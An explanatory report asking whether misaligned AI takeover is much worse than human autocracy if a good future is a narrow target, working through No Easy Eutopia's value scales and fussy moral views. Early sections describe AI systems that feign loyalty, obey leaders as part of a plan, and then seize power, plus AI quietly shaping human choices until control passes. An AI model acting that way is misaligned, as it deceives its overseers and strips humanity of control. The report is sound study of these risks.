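# Is AI takeover much worse than human autocracy if a good future is a narrow target?

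## What is being compared, and on what scale?

People who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence worry about two ways in which almost everyone could lose their say over the future. In an AI takeover, "misaligned" AI systems, whose goals differ from the ones their developers intended, take power for themselves. In a human autocracy, one person or a small clique uses obedient AI to rule everybody else. On some moral views, the best futures are enormously better than nearly all the others and very hard to reach. If so, both outcomes might miss almost everything worth having, and the gap between them might be small compared with what each loses. This would challenge the natural assumption that AI takeover is plainly worse because a human ruler belongs to the same species as his subjects and probably shares some of their values.

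### The two outcomes

AI takeover happens when AI systems acting against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power over the future. Ryan Greenblatt defines it similarly in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He excludes AIs controlled by some other group of humans, AIs that gained their power by trading with humans and largely kept their side of the deals, and worlds where emulated human minds hold an appreciable share of the power.

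The draft essay *Types of Handoff to AIs* outlines a concrete case, the "Race" ending of the fictional forecast *AI 2027*. A company called OpenBrain runs many thousands of copies of Agent-4, a system that is better than any human at programming and hacking. Agent-4 seems loyal but isn't, and it helps to secure its own network, advises the company's leaders, and gets the job of designing its successor, Agent-5, and making sure that Agent-5 has the right goals. For months afterwards, executives and politicians keep arguing and giving orders, and the AIs obey them as part of their plan before taking over the world.

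AI takeover need not mean that everyone dies. Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people alive would die in expectation, with roughly a 25% chance of literal extinction. His estimates aren't higher because keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a faint motive to spare people might be enough. A commenter on the notes disagreed, and put the chance of AIs caring even a little about people at no more than 10–15%.

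Human autocracy, the other outcome, means that one person or a very small group gains lasting, effectively total power, probably with the help of obedient AI. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. *AI-enabled coups*, an online summary of a longer report, gives a short fictional example. In 2030 the US government puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of its most advanced AI development. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has those systems build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system, including those the military deploys. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves's robots surround the White House and he declares himself head of state.

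So far, this is a coup in one country. It becomes human autocracy in the full sense only if Reeves's power extends to the rest of the world and lasts. Forethought's full report, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), treats this as a real possibility because very rapid AI progress might let the leading country dominate all the others.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales calls humanity "disenfranchised" to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. Full disenfranchisement would rule out even the influence of a lone dictator. Human autocracy leaves nearly everyone powerless, but some human's choices still steer events, which is not the case under AI takeover. How much that difference matters depends on what the human in question would choose.

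Some cases are hard to classify as either human autocracy or AI takeover, such as when a leader seizes power with AI that only pretends to be loyal. Forethought expects that such a coup might succeed for a while, until the AI systems took power themselves. In a comment on the online summary, Finnveden asked how to classify the period before then, when the AIs are almost certain to end up in power but, for convenience in international politics, keep a leader who believes he is in charge. Human autocracy requires lasting power, so this case counts as AI takeover.

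People may not be able to tell at the time whether the human ruler or the AI is in control. *Types of Handoff to AIs* compares a ruler who relies on AI to a child king with a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the Vizier. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes a slower version, in which AI comes to shape all the options that people choose among, and there may be no clear moment when control passes.

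### Why either could last

Past tyrannies ended because rulers died, heirs wanted different things, subjects rebelled or foreign armies arrived. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove all of these sources of change. In his central example, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can, to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. The power puts this AGI in charge of the police and the army, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident can destroy it. As the working systems learn and change, the power reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals.

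A ruler might also avoid death. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a ruler would not need to terrorise anyone if he could design the next generation to approve of him. Hadshar adds that strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do all the work and fighting, and that a ruler of the whole world has no foreign rivals.

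An AI that had taken over would start with some of these advantages, since digital minds do not age and can copy themselves exactly. It would still have to make sure that its successors kept its goals. Its developers had failed to solve this same problem, though the AI would presumably be better at it than they were.

MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it is likely enough to matter. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that any power would dominate forever. He argues that even one that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. He may be right, but the aliens would presumably arrive whether a human or an AI was in charge, and either could waste the future before then.

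### Putting a number on a future

Comparing how much each outcome loses requires a measure of how good a future is. This report uses the scale from *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. Extinction has a value of 0, and a best feasible future has a value of 1. *No Easy Eutopia* defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, according to a well-informed estimate of the probabilities. The chance of a future at least this good is about one in ten thousand, though people may be able to imagine better worlds.

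Every other future gets its number from a gamble. Take a future F, and compare having F for certain with a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. When p is close to 1 the gamble is better than F, and when p is close to 0 it is worse. Somewhere in between the two are exactly as good as each other, and that p is the value of F:

v(F) = p when F is exactly as good as a chance p of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of extinction.

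Their main test case is a world they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live in it at any one time, on Earth or beyond it if they prefer, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything they like so long as they harm nobody, and can choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without putting the world at risk. Bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little.

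The value of common-sense utopia depends heavily on whether a moral view puts an upper limit on how much value there can be. *No Easy Eutopia* illustrates this with made-up numbers, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. On a view with an upper limit, common-sense utopia gets 0.8, so a guarantee of it is better than a 75% chance of the best feasible future but worse than an 85% chance, with extinction otherwise. On a view with no upper limit, a far larger civilisation could contain far more of whatever matters, and common-sense utopia gets 0.0001. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would then be ten times as good as common-sense utopia for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that judgements of this kind seem bizarre, and it is fair to count that against the views that imply them.

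A future's score is relative to the best possible future, and in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing a future with a tiny score as barren or hollow. Common-sense utopia would be far better than the world today, and all the joy and freedom in it would be real, however small its score. The test also concerns only which prospect is better, so someone could accept that the gamble is better and still think it very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

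A future counts as extinction, and scores 0, if the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. MacAskill thinks that an AI which disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own, which might be worth something. A takeover in which every human died could therefore score above 0. As he points out in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, calling AI takeover bad for the long term means judging that the AI civilisation would be worse than the human-controlled one, not just that some civilisation is better than none.

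Either outcome could also score below 0 if it contained enough misery. To measure a negative value, we compare the certainty of extinction with a gamble between the best feasible future and the terrible one. If extinction is exactly as good as a coin toss between those two futures, the terrible one has a value of −1.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly-great" and one worth more than 0.9 a "eutopia". Crossing a threshold adds no extra value, so a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 is worth the same as one from 0.1 to 0.2. The thresholds let us ask how often, on a given moral view, we should expect things to turn out nearly as well as they could.

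A moral view is easygoing if many of the likely futures come close to the best feasible one, and fussy if few do. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a spread of likely futures in which humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever that is. A view is fussy if, by its standards, mostly-great futures are very unlikely on that spread, say less than 1%. Leaving out extra effort separates the size of the target from the skill of whoever is aiming at it. Fussiness is a matter of degree, and it describes the view rather than the person, so a cheerful, tolerant person can have a very fussy view about what the universe should contain.

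### Views that do not fit the scale

The gamble test works only if a view ranks all gambles consistently. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard conditions for expected utility. Of any two prospects, one must be better or they must be equally good (completeness). If A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C (transitivity). Mixing the same third prospect into two gambles in equal measure must not change which is better (independence). Value must not jump suddenly as the probabilities shift (continuity). A view can meet these conditions without holding that the right act is always the one with the best results, but some reasonable views do not meet them.

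Completeness is the most doubtful of the four, and *No Easy Eutopia* describes it as a very substantive assumption. Someone might think that peace and freedom are too different to weigh on one scale, so a peaceful world under a permanent dictator is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a free world at constant risk of war. Continuity can also fail. If no gamble with any risk of extinction, however small, could be as good as certain survival, then no value of p below 1 makes the two sides equal, and common-sense utopia gets no number between 0 and 1. Other people reject the idea of impartial goodness altogether, and with it any impartial ranking of whole futures.

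People who hold such views can still compare AI takeover with human autocracy, and they may be sure that one is worse. But they may be unable to say how much worse, which they would need to do to judge whether the two losses are nearly equal. So the argument from a narrow target can apply only to people whose moral views let them measure how much worse one outcome is than another.

### The claim to test

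Even if a good future is a narrow target, that does not settle how close any particular future would come to it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, gives the example of flight. Very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. Similarly, a ruler or an AI that aimed at the best future might get close to it. MacAskill argues that human-directed futures probably differ dramatically in value, which makes it less safe to assume that a human in charge means a good result. Neither essay infers from these premises that AI takeover and human autocracy would be nearly equally bad. The hypothesis below makes that inference, using a loss ratio, which is the share of value lost under AI takeover divided by the share lost under human autocracy.

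If only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, a world seized by misaligned AI and a world ruled by a few humans would both lose nearly all of it. The loss ratio would then be close to 1, and AI takeover would be only slightly worse than human autocracy.

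## Why might a very good future be a narrow target?

The hypothesis depends on very good futures being so rare that anyone who takes control without aiming for one will almost certainly miss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about misaligned AI, made an early argument for this in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values in detail.

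### Leaving one thing out

Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom works out the best experience it can have and replays it forever. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels as though it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. A third makes real discoveries but puts no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible. He thinks all three futures would be close to worthless. His claim is that there is more than one value whose loss alone would be enough to ruin the future, not that this is true of every value. *Complexity of value*, an explanatory page on the Alignment Forum, compares getting most values right to dialling nine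 of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not be capable of boredom. Trying new things is how a mind finds better ones, but a mind interested only in results would explore for a while and then repeat the best option it had found. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution, and a mind that lacks that desire has no reason to acquire it.

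Several people disagreed in the comments on the original post. Robin Hanson asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human values in the first place. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks fortunate only because we judge it by the values it gave us. Another commenter objected that the claim was not properly defined, because what most minds would do depends on how the minds are picked. This objection is fair, since an AI whose developers tried to give it human values, even if they partly failed, is not a random draw from all possible goals.

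Another objection in the same thread compared human values to Deep Blue, the chess computer, which judged positions with a formula of about 8,000 parts. Someone who lost the formula could build a working replacement knowing only that the aim was to win at chess. Human values may also be made of many parts that serve some simpler aim. The reply was that people care about the parts themselves, which seems right about friendship and humour at least.

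It also matters whether a mind has lost a value or gained an extra one. *On the fragility of values* considers an AI that maximises the sum of the correct values, U, and some irrelevant goal, W. If W can never contribute more than one unit, the AI will never give up more than one unit of U for it, so the world stays good as long as one unit is a small part of the total. On this account, values are fragile when people try to define them, but fairly robust once the definition is complete. A comment on it adds that something can be plentiful without anyone aiming for it, as when the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it.

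Two more comments on Yudkowsky's post bear on the comparison between AI takeover and human autocracy. According to one, a slightly wrong goal leads to a dull universe only if a single power can pursue it relentlessly, because competition would otherwise keep things varied. AI takeover and human autocracy both remove that competition. According to the other, humans differ so much among themselves that a future faithful to somebody's human values could still horrify the rest of us, though it would be better than a galaxy of paperclips. Yudkowsky's argument is about minds that, unlike a dictator's, did not inherit human values. It would count equally against a dictator only if the differences between humans were also enough to ruin the future.

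### Mistakes that nobody would notice

In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a rich, free and human society could go badly wrong. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. These wrongs usually came from people's beliefs rather than a shortage of resources. Most moral outlooks also imply that something is terribly wrong today, though they disagree about what. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and people who care equally about all countries point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress factory farming, which they think may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

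Greater wealth might fix some of this, but they suggest that a common-sense utopia could still go wrong in how it treats digital minds, meaning beings with moral status that run on computers. If people can own digital minds and do what they like with them, as they now do with software, those minds' lives might be much worse than they could have been, and there may be far more of them than of us. If death is bad in itself, switching them off after each task would be a disaster too. But giving them full voting rights could also go wrong. They would soon be the majority, because they can multiply faster, and if there is something specially important about human values, almost everything worthwhile might then disappear.

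A society could also go wrong by choosing the wrong population size. Suppose the same resources could support either a billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or a trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is ten times as good. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed positive amount from each person's wellbeing before adding. If that amount is 2, the smaller population is worth 98 billion and the larger one is worth minus 1,000 billion, which is far worse than having no people at all. A society that chose the wrong theory might never discover its mistake, because its people could still be glad to be alive.

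Philosophers also disagree about what wellbeing is. Hedonists think that only conscious experience matters. Others add goods such as knowledge and friendship, or think that wellbeing means getting what you want. At present these theories mostly have the same practical implications, because money, health and education tend to improve wellbeing on all of them. But the implications would diverge for a civilisation that could design new kinds of mind. It might fill the universe with "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss that never learn anything or make a friend. This could be close to the best possible future if hedonism is true, but nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge matter.

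Most people would still say that common-sense utopia sounds about as good as things could get. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this feeling may be unreliable, like the belief that one more success would make your life complete. People who achieve that success soon notice how much better things could still be. They add that future people might not notice anything missing, especially if they can engineer their own preferences to match what they have.

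These examples show that a future could be nearly perfect on one moral view and nearly worthless on another, but that alone does not make the target narrow on either view. For a hedonist, wellbeing is a difficult issue only if most of the likely futures neglect conscious experience, and some people would build the happiness machines on purpose. The argument relies heavily on the number of issues. MacAskill and Moorhouse's online summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), lists thirteen, including how to divide up space and how to trade happiness against suffering. If a very good future required getting all thirteen right, a civilisation with an even chance on each would succeed about once in 8,000 tries. With a 90% chance on each, it would succeed about a quarter of the time. Nobody has good estimates of these chances.

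### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument is a model of how one flaw could remove most of a future's value. Suppose that value is the product of several scores between 0 and 1, for things like happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free clones then does badly, because its low diversity score makes the whole product low. In their example, the six scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021.

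In their main example there are five factors, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of the others. Each factor averages one half, so the average value of the future is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03.

A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. So a future can be better than three quarters of the alternatives and still have only 7% of the value of a really good one.

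Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future in this example, although their formal definition uses the 99.99th. At the 99.99th percentile, the product is about 0.64, and a mostly-great future must be worth more than half of that. The chance of such a future is about 0.6%, which is below the 1% threshold for a fussy view.

The result depends heavily on multiplying the scores. If the value of a future were the average of the five scores instead, most futures would be mostly-great. It also matters whether the factors are independent. A civilisation that thinks carefully about population size will probably think carefully about digital minds too, and a tyrant who cares only about his own glory may get both wrong. In the extreme case all five scores are always equal. Here are the results for each version, with the 99.99th percentile set at 1:

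| How the five scores combine | Average value of a future | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, always equal | 0.17 | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.55 | 62% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer some reasons to treat the value of a future as the product of several factors. On total utilitarianism, the value of a population is its size times its average wellbeing, so a vast civilisation of the wrong kind of beings is worth almost nothing. They also point out that personal wealth is spread roughly as it would be if it were the product of many causes. But wealth is a means to other things, and how people acquire it is weak evidence about how ultimate goods combine. They also draw a comparison with a person whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain. They think this person's wellbeing may be much closer to the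 median than to that of the best lives. This is plausible, but it is a much milder penalty than multiplying by a number near zero.

Some factors probably multiply and others add. A future without consciousness may have no value, whatever else it contains. A future without humour would be worse, but probably not worthless. The model also assumes that very low scores are as likely as high ones. If a civilisation always scored at least 0.8 on all five factors, the average product would be 0.59.

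A commenter on the online summary objected that if value depends on a great many factors, any attempt to improve the future will still leave many of them wrong. Going from a ten-billionth of the best possible value to a billionth is a tenfold gain, but trivial compared with what is still missing. The commenter thought it more important to protect the worlds in which things would otherwise reliably go right, for example by preventing a "nasty whimsical permanent dictatorship", whether AI or human. MacAskill replied that the objection works if there are a hundred factors, but perhaps not if there are five.

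The model does become absurd with a hundred factors. The average product is less than 10⁻³⁰, and a middling future is worth less than a hundred-trillionth as much as one at the 99.99th percentile. Even that percentile is no longer a sensible benchmark, because more than 99% of the expected value comes from the best 0.01% of futures. Another commenter on the summary had asked more generally whether anything important happens in that top 0.01%. If every moral question got its own factor, there might be hundreds, and the numbers would be even more extreme. That seems a good reason not to treat every moral question as a separate factor that can ruin everything.

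A product of scores between 0 and 1 can also never be negative, so the model leaves out futures that are worse than extinction. Allowing negative scores doesn't help, because two negatives multiply to a positive. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms concede a similar problem in *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020), where they consider multiplying people's wellbeing instead of adding it. Their method works only if everyone's wellbeing is positive or everyone's is negative. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explains that he and MacAskill left negative futures out of the series to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore. Leaving them out is a serious gap when comparing a cruel dictator with an indifferent AI.

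### How much better are the best things?

The third argument concerns how much value a civilisation gets from each unit of resources. Unlike people's heights, which cluster around the average, wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers have a "fat tail", which means that extreme cases are common enough to make up a large part of the total. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that value per unit of resources is probably like this too. The best use of matter and energy might be a planet that flourishes for ages, or a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, but most other uses would produce far less value from the same resources. This matters most on linear views, since on some bounded views a civilisation could make up for using its resources badly by using more of them.

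Some of Moorhouse and MacAskill's evidence comes from people's accounts of extraordinary experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy that love brought him. Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. They suspect both men were exaggerating.

They also cite a survey in Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023). The hypothesis is that the strongest pleasures and pains people can experience are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. In 2019, workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, described the most intense pleasures and pains of their lives, rated them from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times as intense the strongest was as the second strongest.

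Of the 110 people who responded, 13 seemed to be bots or not to be answering seriously. Removing unclear and contradictory answers left 77 usable ones about pain and 77 about pleasure. The median ratio was 2 for both. The averages were higher, 5.6 for pain and 6.0 for pleasure, because a few people gave ratios as high as 50 or 99. If the top two experiences in a life differ by a factor of two, a hundredfold range overall doesn't seem far-fetched, since it takes only seven doublings.

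Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people whose experiences followed either a bell curve or a lognormal distribution, which has a heavier tail. The lognormal version matched the survey answers more closely, whether each simulated person remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. However, they rescaled all the ratios to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the simulation tested the shape of the spread but not its size. They also tested only these two distributions.

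The survey is weak evidence, and the researchers describe their support for the hypothesis as cautious. It was small, and it relied on people's memories and their ability to put numbers on feelings. Of the 77 usable answers about pain, 12 came from people who had rated their second most intense pain above their most intense one. Respondents may also have exaggerated, as Russell and Dostoevsky perhaps did. But some of the researchers' choices worked against their hypothesis. They left out ratios of 100 or more and asked for the 0-to-10 ratings first, which may have nudged people towards smaller ratios.

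Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure how intense human experiences are, not how much value a civilisation could get from a given amount of energy. Moorhouse and MacAskill go further by arguing that Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains, and that larger or differently organised minds might be capable of far better experiences. This is possible, but nobody has observed such a mind. One objection that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy discuss could support the idea. If strong feelings require energy, evolution should have made ours only as strong as survival required. That would keep the human range small without limiting minds designed to have intense experiences.

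Moorhouse and MacAskill think the argument holds even for someone who is unsure whether the distribution of value has a thin or a fat tail. If you give the two equal odds and average them, extreme values are half as likely as they would be on the fat-tailed distribution alone, so your overall expectation still has a fat tail. This is correct, and the possibility of enormously valuable uses of resources should therefore weigh heavily in an estimate of what is at stake. But averaging does not make a narrow target any more likely. Someone who gives even odds to the thin-tailed distribution should still think there is a 50% chance that the best uses of resources are not far better than other good ones.

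### An island or a landscape?

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The trip is easier if the island is large and close, if the crew navigates well, or if they can send out several boats.

A reader in the discussion thread with Moorhouse accepted that the very best futures lie in a tiny region, but preferred to picture society as a ship already at sea, drifting through better and worse waters. On this picture, the task is to improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better waters. It might end up at a local optimum, better than everything nearby but well short of the best. The reader thought this could be very good in absolute terms, and asked why anyone should steer for the tiny region when they will probably miss it.

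Moorhouse agreed that the island analogy was confusing. It implies that every voyage either succeeds or fails, but life on a ship that misses the island could be delightful or miserable. Similarly, a dictator and an AI who ruled permanently could both miss the best futures by a long way and still produce very different worlds. How much worse one is than the other therefore depends on the value of the whole range of possible futures, not just the best ones.

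Moorhouse also doubted that a narrow target justifies reckless attempts to hit it. His example of a bad gamble was centralising power massively and hoping that whoever held it would make the right decisions. He expected that aiming for a truly great future would usually involve similar actions to making steady improvements, and he thought concentrating power looked bad for both.

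## Which moral views are fussy and which are easygoing?

On fussy moral views, a future that falls short of the best ones loses nearly all the value it could have had, while on easygoing views it loses very little. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill sort views by how the maximum value a civilisation could achieve grows with its resources, meaning all the matter, energy and space it will ever control. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy, mainly because of problems they see in the easygoing ones.

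Moorhouse and MacAskill first ask whether value has an upper limit, as bounded views hold. If it has none, achievable value might grow faster than resources, in proportion to them (as on linear views), or more slowly. They set aside faster growth, because it could justify a high risk of extinction for the sake of settling space slightly sooner. They also set aside growth that keeps slowing but never stops, which combines most of the problems of linear and bounded views. That leaves linear and bounded views.

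### Linear views

On a linear view, what happens in one large region of space adds the same amount to the total value whatever happens elsewhere. The standard example is total utilitarianism. A civilisation that starts from Earth could reach about 20 billion galaxies. If an ideal society filled the Milky Way and nobody used the other galaxies for anything very good, the result would be worth about one 20-billionth of a best feasible future.

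Common-sense utopia does far worse. It occupies roughly one star system out of 10²², so even if its people used all the matter in that system perfectly, it would score about 10⁻²², far below the 0.0001 in Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration.

Using all the universe's resources isn't enough for a mostly-great future either. A future's score is roughly the share of resources used, multiplied by the value each unit yields relative to the best use. A civilisation that used all resources at 40% of the best yield would score 0.4, and one that used 60% of them at 80% of the best yield would score 0.48, so neither future would be mostly-great. Since the value of each region adds up independently, there is presumably one arrangement of matter that yields the most value, and the best outcome repeats it as often as possible. If value per unit of resources has a fat tail, nearly everything else a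 civilisation might build would yield well under half as much.

For a total utilitarian, a good future would be a narrow target even if extra resources mattered less and less, because the future would still have to be organised around a very unusual aim. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider one way this could happen. A total utilitarian might care less about filling galaxies than about finding some way to create infinite value, or about trading with distant civilisations or with beings who are simulating our world. People would presumably try the most promising options first, so further resources would add less value.

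Linear views are therefore fussy, but many people reject them because of what they imply about gambles. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is about 10¹⁷ times better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Philosophers call this implication "fanaticism", and it is one of the main reasons to think that value has a limit.

### Limits on the value of the whole universe

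The most natural bounded view puts a limit on the value of everything that exists, so each extra bit of good adds less than the one before. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this view would in practice be as fussy as a linear one, even though a modest civilisation might seem able to get most of the way to the limit. They say that the universe is probably enormous and contains a vast number of alien civilisations, so humanity can only change the total amount of good by a tiny fraction. Over such a small range, the curve relating value to the amount of good is almost straight, and each extra galaxy would count for about as much as the last.

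*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves a similar result for average utilitarianism, on which a world is as good as the average wellbeing of its inhabitants. Suppose we can create either 100 people with a wellbeing of 10 each or 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 7 each. If nobody else exists, the smaller group is better because its average is higher. But suppose many other people already exist, with an average wellbeing of 5. How much each group raises the overall average then depends mostly on its total wellbeing above 5, which is 100 × 5 = 500 for the smaller group and 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 for the larger. The larger group is better if the background population is more than 200. With a big enough background population, the average view gives the same rankings as a critical-level view that subtracts 5 from each person's wellbeing.

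These arguments assume a populated universe. If we are alone, the total consists only of what we contribute, and the curve bends as we add to it. If the universe is infinite and already contains infinite good, a bounded total might already be at its limit, and nothing we did would change it.

The shape of the curve matters too. Suppose the value of the universe is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the net amount of good in it, and one unit is a common-sense utopia. If aliens contribute B and we contribute h, we raise the total by

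e⁻ᴮ × (1 − e⁻ʰ).

The aliens shrink the value of everything we could do by the same factor, e⁻ᴮ, which cancels out when we set the value of the best feasible future to 1. Common-sense utopia then scores about 0.63 however many aliens there are, so a limit on the value of the whole universe doesn't guarantee fussiness. But this curve has an awful consequence, because a future with ten more units of bad than good would score about −22,000, and a one-in-22,000 chance of it would cancel out an otherwise certain best feasible future.

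### Limits on what humanity adds

The other option is to limit the value of the difference humanity makes, and to ignore how much good there is elsewhere. The limit has to be low, because if it takes billions of galaxies to get near it, the view is roughly linear over everything we could reach.

It then matters how a view combines good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad things, such as lives of suffering. Let g be the amount of good in humanity's future, b the amount of bad, and v a function that flattens out as the amounts grow. There are two ways to put them together:

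- separate aggregation: value = v(g) + v(−b)
- joint aggregation: value = v(g − b)

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that has 5 units of good and no bad. The value function here is v(x) = x / (1 + |x|), which has limits at 1 and −1. Separate aggregation applies v to the good and the bad separately, so the mixed future is worth 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the pure one is worth 0.83. Joint aggregation applies v to the good minus the bad, so the mixed future is worth v(9) = 0.90 and is better than the pure one, which is still worth 0.83.

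Separate aggregation makes small amounts of bad extremely important. Suppose that a common-sense utopia in one star system gets us halfway to the upper limit on value, and that goods and bads count symmetrically. One star system of equally intense misery then takes us halfway to the lower limit. Now imagine a civilisation across all 10²² stars we could reach, with one part in 10²² of its resources producing misery. Its goods are worth almost 1, but its bads add up to one star system of misery and are worth −0.5. The total is no more than 0.5, so the future isn't mostly-great. The same fraction of the world's current wealth, which is about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent.

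If bads count for more than goods, as many people believe, even less would be enough. There may also be no lower limit on a future's value, since it seems any terrible future could be made twice as bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill find a lower limit implausible. In a world close to the limit, a vast amount of extra suffering would make things barely worse, and if goods and bads are added up separately, a little extra happiness would justify it.

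The calculation is right, but "one part in 10²²" makes the misery sound trivial. A mirror image of common-sense utopia would have a hundred billion people suffering at any one time. Someone could reasonably think that this ruins a future, however much joy there is elsewhere. With separate aggregation, it is the total amount of bad that does the damage, so the size of a civilisation matters as much as how clean it is. Here is what happens with the same function v when 1% of everything is bad, compared with a linear view on which all the good is of the best possible kind:

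| Star systems settled | Linear | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁻²² | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | about 10⁻²¹ | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 100 | about 10⁻²⁰ | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01 | 1.00 |

With separate aggregation, a civilisation of ten star systems does well despite its flaws, but one of 10,000 is barely better than extinction. So these views are fussy only if most of the likely futures are large. Moorhouse and MacAskill do expect widespread settlement of other star systems if humanity survives, but that is an empirical forecast, not a moral claim. Also, if even the futures at the 99.99th percentile contained some misery, the benchmark for a mostly-great future would be lower.

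On views with joint aggregation and a low limit, a future can contain a lot that is bad and still come close to the best, as long as the good clearly outweighs the bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that such views are probably easygoing.

### Three objections to the easygoing option

Under joint aggregation, a tiny change can make a large difference to how good a future is. If a million galaxies of misery are exactly balanced by a million galaxies of joy, the net good is zero, so this future is no better or worse than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star raises the score to 0.5. It seems absurd that one happy star system could make so much difference to a universe with a million galaxies of misery.

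To avoid the tipping problem, a commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggested multiplying people's average wellbeing by a function of their number that levels off as the population grows. In the balanced universe the average is zero, and one more happy star system barely changes it. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the problem, and said that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest version, but he thought it still had most of the other problems of joint aggregation. The view may not be easygoing either, because it limits the value of adding people but not the value of making their lives better. If some possible minds could have lives a thousand times better than the best human ones, common-sense utopia would score no more than about 0.001.

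The second objection is that limiting the value of our own contribution conflicts with "stochastic dominance". One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a better chance of reaching some level. It seems obvious that we should prefer such an option. But suppose there is a 50% chance that aliens have produced 10 units of good and a 50% chance that they have produced none. Humanity can choose between two plans:

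| | Aliens produced 0 | Aliens produced 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady plan | we add 10, total 10 | we add 10, total 20 |
| Uneven plan | we add 21, total 21 | we add 1, total 11 |

The steady plan gives even odds of a universe worth 10 or 20, and the uneven plan gives even odds of 11 or 21, so the uneven plan is clearly better for the universe. But if we apply the same v only to our own contribution, the steady plan is worth 0.91 and the uneven plan averages 0.73. We would then choose the plan that is worse for the universe because it guarantees that we make a sizeable difference ourselves.

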